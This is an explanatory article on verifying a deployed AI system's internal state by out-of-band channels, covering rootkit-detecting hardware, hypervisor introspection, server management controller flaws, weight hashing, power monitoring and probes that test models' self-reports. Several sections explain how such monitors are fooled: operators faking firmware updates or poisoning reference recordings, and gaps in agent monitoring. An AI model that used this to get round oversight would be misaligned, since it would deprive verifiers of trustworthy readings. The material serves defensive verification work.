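# Trusted out-of-band inspection of a deployed AI system's internal state

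## What out-of-band inspection is and what counts as internal state

Out-of-band inspection means reading a computer system by a path that the system's own software does not provide. Such a path is useful because ordinary inspection relies on that software, which an attacker may have altered. For example, when an administrator runs a command to list the running programs, the command gets the list from the kernel (the core of the operating system, through which other programs reach memory and hardware). If an attacker has altered the kernel so that it leaves some programs out, the list is wrong, and a clean copy of the command doesn't help because it gets its data from the same kernel. In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues describe this problem for rootkits, the programs that intruders install to hide their presence on a machine they have taken over. Their solution was a plug-in card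 that reads the machine's memory without going through the kernel.

A company may state that a particular model answers its customers' requests, that outside testers examined this same version, or that a data centre serves customers and trains no new models. By default, someone who wants to check these claims has only the company's statements, the server's logs and the model's own replies. The *host* is the machine and software on which the AI system runs. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the host and declares what it does. The *verifier* is the party that wants to know what the host is actually doing without relying on the operator's word. It may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or possibly a rival state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into checking that the declared uses of AI chips are what the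 operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Asking the operator is a poor way to do the first check and almost useless for the second.

### In-band and out-of-band

A modern server, for example, contains a small second computer called a management controller. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes this controller as operating separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down. An administrator can request the controller's firmware version in two ways. She can log in to the server and send the request through its operating system and an internal link, or she can send it from another machine over the network to the controller's own socket. *The iLO Redfish Host Interface (Virtual NIC)*, documentation from the server maker HPE, calls the first route in-band and the second out-of-band. The same request reaches the same controller either way,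 but on the in-band route the server's operating system carries the request and the reply, and could alter either.

Servers built for AI support both in-band and out-of-band monitoring. Lenovo's *Management options* lists nvidia-smi, a tool for in-band monitoring of the GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in an AI system), and a management controller with its own interface.

Administrators value out-of-band access mainly because it still works when the operating system has crashed. A verifier needs a stricter definition, in which an *out-of-band channel* is a path for reading a system that does not pass through the software being checked. A current clamp around a power cable meets this definition. The management controller also meets it when the verifier suspects the operating system, but it is little use to a verifier who suspects the operator, because the operator holds the controller's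 password.

### Who may misreport

Three parties can give a verifier a false account, and they do it for different reasons.

Host software does this when an intruder has modified it, as in the rootkit case. The operator is then usually the victim, and often also the verifier.

The operator may have something to hide. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the possible adversaries of AI governance by role (developer, deployer, end user, and whoever fine-tunes or builds on the model). Its examples of dishonest deployers are one that lies about which model it is running and one that subverts attestation, the signed hardware statement of what a machine has loaded. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and found none adequate against a highly capable, state-backed deployer. An operator can also misreport unintentionally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports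 that evaluators from the research organisation METR examined how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally and found that the monitoring covered only traffic from one product, Claude Code, and missed all calls to subagents. Even an honest summary of those records would have been incomplete.

Anyone designing an inspection channel has to choose how much dishonesty by the audited party to plan for. The strictest standard in the auditing literature is what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls treaty-grade verification, where the conclusions have to hold even if the audited party takes every chance to cut corners and deceive. In practice, most auditors assume far less dishonesty, and a channel that is good enough for a cooperative company can fail completely against a hostile one.

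The third party is the model, whose output may contain claims about its own workings. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested such claims in eight open-weight models. Ferrara altered one known piece of a model's internal computation, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Sham runs used the same question without the alteration, to measure how often a model would answer yes regardless. The score was the chance that an altered run ranked above a sham run, so guessing would score 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored about 0.5007.

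Ferrara detected the alteration by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. The probe distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, where guessing gives 50%. Another model, trained to give exactly this kind of report, got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right, so it was possible to pass the test. One ordinary model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence dropped after an alteration, enough for a score of 0.647.

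These results cover only fairly small models, of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and one class of alteration. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used a related technique, planting a concept in a model's internal numbers, and did obtain accurate self-reports, though inconsistently. The capacity therefore probably exists in some models some of the time, but a verifier cannot tell from the text alone which reports are accurate. A model can also give a false report without deceiving, because it can be wrong about itself in the way that people are often wrong about why they chose something.

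A channel is independent only relative to one of these parties. The table sets four channels against the three.

| Channel | Independent of the model's text? | Independent of the host software? | Independent of the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a question about itself | No | No | No |
| A probe on the model's internal numbers, run by the operator | Yes | No | No |
| The management controller, under the operator's password | Yes | Largely | No |
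| A current probe on the power cable, owned by the verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, as to the instrument |

The second row causes the most confusion. A probe like Ferrara's bypasses what the model writes, so in that respect it is a real second path. But if the operator trains the probe, runs it and sends the verifier a chart of the results, the verifier still has to trust the operator. The operator could have run the probe on another model or left out days with unfavorable results.

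*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) states two of the assumptions behind the last row: that nobody can forge the meter's trace, and that the work the operator declared really ran. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption, so another method is needed for that.

Independence matters to the operator too, since it may have good reason to distrust a device that the verifier brings into its building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design for cases where neither side trusts the other. It taps every data cable between a data centre and the outside world, and it uses no processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres. Where the design needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly with a coin-flip protocol, so that neither can fix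 the result.

### The layers of internal state

A system's *internal state* at a given moment consists of its code, the numbers that make up the model, the numbers the model computes as it works, and stored records such as logs. A verifier can read this state at several levels. At each level, the verifier needs a *reference*, a known-good value or recording to compare the reading with, but one does not always exist.

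**Physical activity.** A working chip draws current, and the current varies with the work. The current is strictly an effect of the internal state, not part of it, but it is the easiest thing to read from outside because a meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on any software. There is no published value for the current that a given GPU should draw while it serves a given model, so someone has to produce the reference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of a GPU doing the declared work and compared later readings with the recording. The alternative is to calculate the expected signal from a description of the workload and the hardware, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

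**Loaded code** includes the kernel, the drivers and the program that feeds requests to the model. It can have a known-good value, usually a hash. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from data of any length. The same input always gives the same string, and if the function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a different input that gives that string too. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The letters "b" and "c" differ by one bit in a computer's memory, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03. Because even a small change in the input gives a very different hash, a verifier can compare two very large files by comparing two short strings. A hash taken for such a comparison is called a *measurement*.

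Petroni and colleagues hashed the kernel's instructions when they believed the machine was clean, then had their card recompute the hashes while the machine ran and report any difference. A difference did not always mean an attack, because an administrator loading a new driver also changes the hash. With their prototype, a person had to decide whether a change was legitimate. The reference hashes were also reliable only if the machine had been clean when they were made. A verifier who can get the expected hash from the software's publisher avoids this second problem, provided the publisher is trustworthy.

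**Weights.** A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Each small unit in the model multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so weights of 0.5 and −2 with inputs of 3 and 1 give −0.5. The model in Kimpson's experiment has 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Large commercial models take up many thousands of times as much storage, but their weights can still be hashed in the same way as code.

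Suppose someone flips one bit in such a file. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 0.50390625. This changes one weight in 168 million by less than one per cent, and users would very probably never notice, but the hash changes completely. A hash is therefore sensitive to changes that may not affect behaviour at all. An operator who rounds all the weights to a shorter format to save memory also gets a new hash, though the model behaves much as before.

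A matching hash has the opposite limitation. It shows that the file is bit-for-bit identical to the reference file, but gives no information about how the model behaves. If the developer trained the model to pursue a hidden aim before the first hash was computed, the hashes will match on every later inspection and the hidden aim will still be there. A match is still useful because it connects earlier test results to the current file. If independent testers examined a model in March and the hash is the same in October, their findings are about the right file. For a secret model, the operator may be the only source of the reference hash, in which case the verifier can detect a change but cannot tell whether the original was what the operator claimed. A correct hash for a file in storage also does not show that the GPU is running that file.

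Hashes can also commit an operator to data that the verifier has never seen. In Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, the taps hash whatever enters and leaves the data centre. An auditor can later demand the original data for any stretch of traffic, and if the operator hands over an edited version, its hash will not match the earlier one. Stored records otherwise have no known-good value, but the earlier hash gives them something like a reference, as long as it left the operator's control when it was made.

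**Activations** are the intermediate results a model computes from an input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. In the small example above, the −0.5 is an activation, and changing the first input from 3 to 4 makes it 0. Kimpson's model has eight layers, each of which outputs 1,024 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so each token produces 8,192 new activations, not counting the intermediate steps inside each layer. No one can publish a list of correct values in advance, because the possible inputs are endless. A verifier who has the weights, the software and the exact input can recompute what the activations should have been, but small differences in arithmetic between runs complicate the comparison. Baker and colleagues treat controlling those differences as a separate engineering problem.

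**What the activations represent.** A verifier usually wants to know something about the model that 8,192 numbers don't directly show, such as whether it has recognised that it is being tested, or whether its stated reason for refusing a request had anything to do with the refusal. The gap between the raw data and facts like these is called the *semantic gap*. It also exists at lower levels, where somebody has to know which bytes in memory form the list of running programs, but a programmer defined that layout and can look it up. A model's internal layout is produced by training and has no documentation.

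At this level there is generally no known-good value. Researchers make one in special cases by putting something known into the model and then looking for it, as Ferrara did with deliberate alterations. Outside such experiments, a successful search shows some of what is in the model, but a failed search does not show that nothing more is there. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) accepts that a probe can separate cases that a model's behaviour does not distinguish, but warns against inferring that a model lacks a feature because nobody found it.

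Known-good values are available mainly for things that are supposed to stay the same, such as code and weights. Electrical current and activations are supposed to change from moment to moment, so their reference values have to come from a recording or a recomputation. Determining what an activation means also requires an experiment.

### Five questions for any channel

Proposals for out-of-band inspection use very different hardware, but they can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

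1. *Who controls the instrument?* Two identical meters are worth different amounts if the operator installed one and the verifier installed and sealed the other. There tends to be a trade here. Baker and colleagues judge that security features inside the AI chip itself would give the fullest view of its use, but those features come from suppliers whom the verifier may not trust. External sensors can come from the verifier, and they see much less.

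2. *What does the host control on the path?* An honest instrument can still read a signal that somebody has arranged. In the threat model of *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* the operator cannot touch the meter, yet it chooses the workload, the values that the chip multiplies, the number formats, the clock speeds and the idle states. All of these affect the power draw.

3. *When does the reading take place?* A hash taken at start-up is evidence about start-up. A check that repeats every 30 seconds leaves 30 seconds in between. Conclusions age as well, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each audit finding carry an explicit validity period, after which people should stop relying on it or look again.

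4. *What does the verifier compare the reading with?* The origin of the reference deserves as much suspicion as the reading. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the resulting monitor can miss later training and raise no alarm on the permitted work. The instrument is sound in that case, and it is the verifier's own recording that hides the violation.

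5. *Is the meaning of the reading known?* A hash that fails to match has one meaning, which is that the bytes differ. A high score from a probe means that the new activations resemble the ones its builder labelled as examples. Whether that resemblance amounts to the thing the verifier was worried about is a separate claim, and someone has to test it on the model in question.

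## Copilot, a plug-in card that checks kernel memory

Copilot is a small computer on a card that plugs into a server and checks the server's kernel for tampering. Petroni and colleagues presented it in 2004, and it is unrelated to the AI assistants of the same name. A kernel is much simpler to inspect than a language model because people wrote its code and know how it is laid out. The verifier is the machine's own administrator, who wants to know whether an intruder has got in. Even in this easy case, several of the problems with inspecting AI systems appear.

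### Why a program on the host cannot do it

Simple rootkits replace the commands that an administrator uses to inspect the machine. She can catch these by running clean copies of the commands from a read-only disc. Clean copies don't help against rootkits that alter the kernel. Most of the kernel rootkits that Petroni and colleagues collected change the *system call table*, where the kernel looks up the address of the function that handles each kind of request from a program. If an intruder replaces one of these addresses with that of his own function, every program that makes that kind of request runs his code. His function can do the normal job but leave a few items out of the answer.

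Some detection programs of the time tried to get around this by examining kernel memory themselves. KSTAT and Samhain read it through an interface that presents the memory as an ordinary file. But the kernel provides that interface, so an altered kernel can supply false contents. Samhain could also hide its own process from intruders, a method rootkits use to hide from administrators. A third program, St. Michael, ran inside the kernel as a *module*, a piece of code that an administrator can add to a running kernel. That gave it more power, but a rootkit already in the kernel could modify or ignore the module.

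Petroni and colleagues describe a partial exception, a technique by Kennell and Jamieson. Another machine sends the suspect host a calculation that covers the host's own kernel code, and times the reply. A tampered host might still produce the right answer, but the extra work of faking it should make the reply late. The technique needs no extra hardware, but it requires a modified kernel, and whoever sets the time limit has to know the host's hardware in detail, down to the size of the processor's cache. One exchange took 7.93 seconds on a 133 MHz PC, which could apparently do little else for most of that time.

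### How the card works

The prototype was an Intel evaluation board with its own processor and memory. It plugged into a PCI slot, which PCs then used for network and graphics cards, and the host needed no new software. In standalone mode, the card can reject all configuration commands from the host's processor, so an intruder on the host cannot reprogram it. The card still draws power from the slot.

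The card reads the host's memory by *direct memory access* (DMA). Network cards and disk controllers move a lot of data, and passing it all through the main processor would be slow, so PC makers let these devices reach memory through a separate memory controller. Copilot reads the kernel by the same route, and the kernel is neither involved in the read nor notified of it.

The card then has to find the right bytes. DMA works with *physical addresses*, which number the actual locations in memory. The kernel works with *virtual addresses*, which the processor converts into physical ones with the help of lookup tables called page tables. For the main part of the 32-bit Linux kernel the conversion was a single subtraction:

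physical address = virtual address − 0xc0000000

Kernel code at virtual address 0xc0100000, for example, is at physical address 0x00100000, one megabyte from the start of memory. The page tables are in this region too, so the card can fetch them by the same subtraction. It then uses them to locate kernel memory elsewhere, such as loaded modules, one 4-kilobyte page at a time. The card does this arithmetic itself, but it relies on page tables that the host's kernel wrote. The method also depends on Linux using a fixed subtraction and never moving kernel memory to disk. Petroni and colleagues say the prototype could not effectively monitor a kernel without these two properties.

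The card hashes the bytes it has read and compares the result with the known-good hash. The prototype did this for the kernel's instructions, the instructions of loaded modules, and the system call table. It checked the table because an intruder can also put new code into empty memory, where there is nothing to compare it with. The card could not easily tell such code from harmless data, because processors of that family did not mark which areas of memory held instructions and which held data. The designers settled for watching the places from which the kernel might jump to the new code, reasoning that code does no harm if it never runs.

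The card sends its results over its own cable to a separate machine, the admin station. Petroni and colleagues made this *out-of-band reporting* one of six requirements for any such card, alongside access to all of physical memory and independence from the host's processor. They also considered a cheaper design in which the card would encrypt its reports and send them through the host, which would protect the reports from alteration but still let an intruder block them. A separate cable prevents that blocking, and the admin station can also poll the card at intervals and alert the administrator if it doesn't answer. The administrator will therefore be alerted if an intruder shuts the host down or keeps resetting its slots so that the card cannot work.

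### The test

Petroni and colleagues tested the card against 12 publicly available rootkits, and it detected each one within 30 seconds of installation. Six were complete rootkits, and the others each demonstrated a single function, such as hiding a process or recording keystrokes.

Copilot caught all 12 rootkits partly because most of them changed memory that it hashed. Ten overwrote entries in the system call table, the only table of its kind that the prototype hashed. An eleventh altered the kernel's instructions, which were also hashed. The last added a hook somewhere else, and the card probably caught it because the rootkit was loaded as a new module. Linux has many other tables that a rootkit could use, and the designers concede that the limited coverage left many opportunities for clever rootkits. Unlike programs that search for the traces of particular rootkits, though, the card looks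 for any change in the regions it hashes, so it can catch new rootkits that alter those regions.

When the card reads memory, it leaves less capacity for the host, because the card and the processor compete for memory access. To measure this effect, the team ran a web server under load from 90 simulated clients, with four half-hour trials for each setting.

| Time between checks | Loss of web-server throughput |
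|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| None (continuous checking) | 13.52% |

The often-quoted overhead of under 1% therefore applies to checks run 30 seconds apart. Petroni and colleagues considered that interval very cautious, since intruders typically broke into a machine and came back days or weeks later. But an intruder who needs only a few seconds could finish between checks.

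### What the card misses

The card reads only main memory. It cannot pause the host's processor or read its registers, the small stores that hold whatever the processor is working on. Petroni and colleagues write that Copilot therefore can never guarantee that no bad code has run. An attacker might also keep the monitored memory looking normal while malicious code sits elsewhere, such as in the processor's cache. The designers doubted that anyone could keep this up for long, but they had not tested it.

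An intruder can also change the kernel and repair it before the next check. The proposed remedy is to check at unpredictable times. Suppose the card makes one quick scan at a random moment in every 30-second period, and the intruder's change lasts for ten seconds within one period. The scan has a one-in-three chance of catching it. If the intruder does this in ten separate periods, the chance of escaping detection every time is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. Random checks therefore work fairly well against an intruder who must make repeated changes, but poorly if one brief change is enough.

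The card takes its known-good hashes from the running kernel, so they are reliable only if the kernel was uncompromised at that time. Hashes of the kernel on the original installation disc can't always replace them, because the kernel in memory may differ from the one on the disc. In Linux 2.6, for example, one of the page tables lies in the middle of the kernel's instructions, and the kernel fills it in while starting up. Petroni and colleagues suggest simulating the start-up to predict what memory should contain, but leave that to future work. More generally, a publisher's hash of a file may not be a usable reference for the same software once it is running.

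A more basic problem came to light in 2007, when the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska announced a demonstration that a compromised host can make hardware memory readers receive something other than the real memory (Schneier, 2007, *Faking Hardware Memory Access*). If the host can do this to a card like Copilot, the hashes may match even though the kernel has changed. The card's software can work correctly and still miss the change, because the data it receives is false.

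### The semantic gap

These problems all concern data that should stay the same, but much of what an administrator wants to know is in data that constantly changes, such as the kernel's table of running processes. That table changes whenever a program starts or stops, so it has no correct hash. It is also hard to read from a card. Software on the host can lock the table so that nothing alters it during a read, but the card cannot, so it may read the table halfway through an update. If the data changes rarely, like the list of loaded modules, the card can read it again. Petroni and colleagues thought rereading was unlikely to work for the process table, which matters because some rootkits hide processes by altering that table.

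Even an accurate reading of memory leaves a semantic gap, because someone must know how Linux arranges its records to tell from the bytes whether a hidden program is running. Hashing mostly avoids this gap, since comparing hashes requires only the data's location and a reference hash. Finding the location takes some knowledge of Linux, as with the page tables, but the card doesn't have to interpret the kernel's instructions.

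When an entry disappears from the process list, the program may have finished, or an intruder may have removed the entry to hide a program that is still running. The list looks the same in both cases, even to a monitor that can decode it. *An Architecture for Specification-Based Detection of Semantic Integrity Violations* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2006) addressed this by checking changing data against written rules about how the parts of a healthy kernel fit together. Linux, for example, keeps one list of processes for its records and another for deciding which process runs next. A rule can require that every process waiting to run also appears in the records. The values can change freely as long as this relation holds. The rule replaces the known-good hash, but someone who understands the kernel has to write it, and it catches only the inconsistencies that its author thought of.

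### Looking in from a hypervisor

*Virtual machine introspection* is another way to read a machine from outside, and it is older than Copilot. Many servers run several *virtual machines*, each with its own operating system, on top of a thin layer of software called a virtual machine monitor or hypervisor. The hypervisor controls the real hardware and can read everything in each virtual machine, including the registers that Copilot cannot reach. It can also stop a virtual machine at a chosen event. In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum named the method in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, which proposed putting the intrusion detector outside the virtual machine and having it use what the hypervisor can read. "Introspection" here means that an outside program inspects the machine, whereas in research on language models it usually means that the model reports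 on itself.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, had to deal with the semantic gap before it could check anything. To inspect the program that handles remote logins, for example, it had to locate the program's code in virtual memory and determine which parts were in physical memory and which were on disk. They adapted an existing tool for analysing crashed Linux systems, which could already turn raw memory into a list of processes or open network connections. With this tool, most of the periodic checks took fewer than 50 lines of code each.

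One of the checks, the "lie detector", listed the virtual machine's processes using the ordinary commands, built a second list from memory, and compared the two. A process that appeared only in the list built from memory was evidence of tampering, whichever part of the system the intruder had altered. The check worked especially well against the rootkits in the test because they all hid processes. It also needs no stored reference, because it compares two lists from the same moment. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had worried that the lists would be slightly out of step and cause false alarms, but they had no trouble with this in practice.

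Livewire's weak point is its translation of memory, which assumes that the kernel arranges its data in the usual way. An intruder who controls the kernel can rearrange that data, and the detector may then keep examining a table that the kernel no longer uses. Garfinkel and Rosenblum regard this weakness as fundamental to their approach. They protected some sensitive parts of memory against changes but left many others open.

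Srivastava, Singh and Giffin extend this objection in *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*. They argue that a detector that relies on the kernel's own records is trusting the kernel again, and so lacks the "honest view" of the system that it needs. They evaded detectors built on a public introspection library by breaking such assumptions about the kernel. Their alternative, Wizard, observes the requests that programs make to the kernel and the hardware operations that follow, and checks whether an unaltered kernel would respond in this way. It takes no data from the kernel's memory. In a test, it detected a program that secretly recorded keystrokes, because the recording caused extra hardware operations. Wizard slowed the programs on the machine by 0% to 25%.

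Hypervisors help against an intruder inside the virtual machine but are much less useful against the operator, who normally installs and runs the hypervisor. A cloud company can use introspection to inspect its customers' virtual machines, but introspection gives no independent view to a customer who distrusts the company. Copilot is better in this respect because the verifier could, in principle, own both the card and the machine that receives its reports.

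### From snapshots to continuous monitoring

Copilot takes snapshots, so it can miss anything that happens between them, and taking them more often adds overhead. Later hardware monitors watched the traffic on the memory bus, the shared connection that carries data between processor and memory. One of them, Vigilare, raised an alarm whenever it detected a write to memory that should never change. This removed the 30-second gap between checks for the kernel's code, but not for process lists and similar data, where writes are normal.

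*KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to changing data. Its hardware detects writes to chosen addresses and records the new value as well as the address. It discards any value on a list of permitted ones and passes the rest to a program on a separate processor. This works well for function pointers, which hold the addresses of kernel functions. Many of these have only one legitimate value, so KI-Mon treats any other as an attack. For a process or module list, the new value alone usually doesn't show whether the change is legitimate, so the write triggers a routine that reads related parts of the kernel and checks whether they still agree. This applies the idea behind the 2006 rules at the moment of the change.

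Lee and colleagues report that this cut the monitoring processor's work by six orders of magnitude compared with repeated snapshots. Their prototype's host processor ran at 50 MHz, far slower than a real server's. Copilot fitted into a slot of an ordinary PC, whereas the KI-Mon prototype put the host and the monitor together on one programmable chip. A verifier would find it difficult to add a monitor like KI-Mon to a server the operator already owns, and would probably have to depend on the chip's manufacturer.

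### What carries over to a model

A model's weights are in some ways easier to check than a kernel, because they don't change during use the way a kernel does when it loads a new driver. A verifier could hash them at random times, or use a Vigilare-type monitor and treat every write to them as suspect until the operator announces an update. The practical problems would be much the same as Copilot's. The weights in use are mostly in the GPUs' own memory, which a card that reads the host's main memory can't necessarily reach. The serving software may also split the weights across several chips or convert their number format, so the verifier needs a reference for the version in memory, as with the running Linux kernel.

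Activations are more like the process table, but they change with every token. A model that produces 50 tokens a second generates 1,500 between checks 30 seconds apart, so occasional snapshots would miss nearly all of its activations. Continuous monitoring would capture them, but KI-Mon needs a list of permitted values, and activations have no such list. They also have no documented design from which someone could write rules like those of 2006.

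The lie detector's method broadly carries over, since a verifier can compare what a model reports about itself with a reading of its activations. Livewire could take its translation from an existing tool, but researchers have to learn the translation for activations from examples and then test whether it is right.

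## The management controller built into servers

Most servers come with a management controller, so a verifier who wants a second computer inside a server doesn't always need to add a card like Copilot. This *baseboard management controller* (BMC) sits on the server's main board and has its own processor, memory and firmware (the built-in software that runs it). An administrator in another building can use it to start a server that is switched off, watch its screen or reinstall its operating system. Server makers sell it under their own names, such as HPE's iLO (Integrated Lights-Out) and Dell's iDRAC. Most controllers support IPMI, a standard from 1998 for monitoring and controlling server hardware, and newer ones also support its intended successor, Redfish.

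### What it can read on an AI server

The controller collects readings from sensors around the server, such as temperatures, voltages and fan speeds. *A Historic First*, an article by the firmware security vendor Eclypsium, says that in AI data centres the controller also monitors the temperature and power consumption of GPUs. These readings can show that an operator's declaration is wrong, for example if the operator declares a group of servers idle but their controllers show them drawing full power for a week. The controller can also list the firmware versions of the server's components and show the server's console, the text that would appear on an attached screen.

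Some of these readings depend on the host more than others. Power figures come from sensors in the power supplies or on the board. A GPU's temperature generally comes from the GPU itself, and a firmware version is often just what the component reports. The console shows whatever the host's software writes to it, so the controller will pass on false output from a compromised host unchanged.

The controller normally can't read the weights or activations in GPU memory. Its links to the GPUs are for management data, and some are very slow. One common type, I²C, carries about a million bits per second in one of its faster modes. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which would take about 13 days to copy over such a link, even if the GPU's firmware allowed it. The link would also be too slow to copy activations as the model produces them. Even the tiny model in Kimpson's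 experiment, running at 50 tokens per second, would generate about 6.5 million bits of layer outputs per second at 16 bits per number.

An administrator could use the controller to restart the server from her own disk image and then read the model's files, if they are stored unencrypted on that server. But the restart ends the activity the verifier wanted to inspect, and the files may differ from what the GPUs had loaded.

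### The rootkit in HP's controllers

In December 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported a rootkit called iLOBleed in the firmware of HP's iLO controllers. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* says the firm had investigated several incidents in Iran since 2020. Because the rootkit was in the firmware, it survived reinstallation of the server's operating system. The attackers used it to wipe the server's disks repeatedly, so restored servers would lose their data again.

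The usual defence against known firmware flaws is to install the latest version, but the iLOBleed rootkit blocked updates while making them appear to succeed. When an administrator tried to update an infected controller, the rootkit displayed the normal success messages and wrote the expected log entries. It also took the new version number from the update and displayed it in the right places, as the Amnpardaz researchers explain in SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*. An administrator who checked the version number would have concluded that the update had worked, even though the old firmware was still running with the rootkit inside it.

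The controller's login page revealed the infection because the attackers had changed the version number but not the page's design. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* explains that HP had redesigned the page for version 2.55, replacing a blue graphic with a black and white one. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a picture from Amnpardaz of an infected controller that displays version number 2.55 but has the interface of version 2.30.

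Livewire's "lie detector" also looked for disagreement between two accounts, but it read one of them directly from memory. Here, the infected controller supplied both the version number and the login page, so the attackers could have removed the discrepancy by copying the new page. Amnpardaz warned that they might do so.

A hash of the firmware would have been much better evidence, but HP gave owners no way to read iLO firmware directly. According to Critical Insight, the researchers had to use known security flaws in older versions to extract the firmware and hash it. Amnpardaz later released a tool that, according to its product page, Padvish's *What is iLO?*, reads out the firmware and compares it with a list of known-good copies. Critical Insight advised owners against the tool because it relies on security flaws and might void the warranty. The tool also reads the firmware through the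 suspect controller, so a more careful rootkit might be able to give it a clean copy.

HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about which servers were at risk. HPE (2022) stated that the attackers had used a flaw it had patched in 2017, and that only iLO 4 was affected, not the newer iLO 5. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, a poster from Amnpardaz agreed that the firm had found the rootkit only in iLO 4. But the poster said that attackers had also targeted the firmware of newer servers, and that installing the latest patches was not enough. An infected controller would only appear to install them, and an attacker could return a clean one to an older, vulnerable version. iLO 5 had a setting to prevent this, but it was off by default. The thread contains no evidence for the attacks on newer servers. The claim about older versions is better supported, because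 Eclypsium also warns that iLO 5 can be exposed in this way. HPE's statement may therefore be correct about this rootkit but still reassure owners of newer servers too much.

Attackers could also infect the controller from the host if they had administrator rights on the server's operating system. The Hacker News' *HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks* (2021) quotes the researchers as saying that this was possible even with the controller's network cable disconnected. A verifier therefore can't rely on a separate cable alone to keep the controller's readings independent of the host. If the host can replace the firmware that produces the readings, it can falsify them.

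### Later flaws, and controllers in GPU servers

iLOBleed affected one manufacturer's product, but many manufacturers buy their controller firmware from the same supplier. AMI's MegaRAC is a widely used example. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085, which lets an attacker take full control of a controller over the network without a password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score. Such an attacker can alter the server's firmware, restart it endlessly or damage its hardware with excessive voltage, according to Eclypsium. For a verifier, the more relevant consequence is that someone with this much control could presumably also make the controller report false readings.

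On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, the first BMC flaw to be listed there. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a deadline of 16 July for US federal agencies to fix the flaw or stop using the product. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation but didn't name the attackers or victims, so the listing doesn't show how common the attacks were.

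In July 2026 the security firm Lava found 36,872 management interfaces running IPMI on the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out password hashes before anyone had logged in, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). An attacker can test password guesses against a hash without contacting the server again. The weakness is in the IPMI 2.0 standard from 2004, and researchers described it publicly in 2013. According to Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers*, AI infrastructure is at particular risk.

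The firm runZero then presented more than a dozen new flaws at the Black Hat security conference. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that they affected controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Many of the flaws require a login, but TechSpot notes that attackers can often get past this by combining them with flaws that don't. An attacker with limited access can then sometimes install older or deliberately altered firmware, the same danger the Amnpardaz poster described four years earlier.

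InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) describes a risk to large AI clusters, where servers often share a management network and one compromised controller may give an attacker a route to others. It doesn't report a case in which this happened. GPU customers who rent whole physical servers face a related problem. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated that altered controller firmware could remain on a rented server after one customer left and affect the next.

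Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes a flaw with milder effects in a management controller used with AMD's MI300X GPUs. Someone with sufficient privileges can use it to crash the management service. The operator has those privileges, so it could create a gap in the readings whenever it wanted and attribute the gap to a known fault.

### Measuring the controller's firmware

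To trust a controller's readings, a verifier needs to know what firmware it is running, and iLOBleed is a good reason not to get this from the controller itself. The usual solution is a *hardware root of trust*, a small protected component that checks the firmware before the controller runs it. In a typical design, the component works as follows when the server receives power:

1. It keeps the controller's processor from starting.
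2. It reads the controller's firmware from storage and hashes it.
3. It checks the manufacturer's digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.
4. It records the hash and lets the controller start. If the check fails, it blocks the start or restores a backup copy.

OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is an open-source design for a separate chip that can do this work. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began in 2022, is also open source, but manufacturers build it into a larger chip, such as a processor, GPU or management controller. Caliptra gives the larger chip a protected place to measure its own firmware as it starts.

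A component of this kind would probably have exposed iLOBleed, because the altered firmware would have had the wrong hash whatever version number the controller displayed. Eclypsium points out that iLO 4 had no hardware root of trust, whereas iLO 5 does. But iLO 5 could still be open to downgrades, because the manufacturer's signature on old, vulnerable firmware is still valid. A component that checks only the signature will accept that firmware unless it also keeps a record of the oldest version allowed. A verifier who receives the hash, however, can see that the controller is running the old version.

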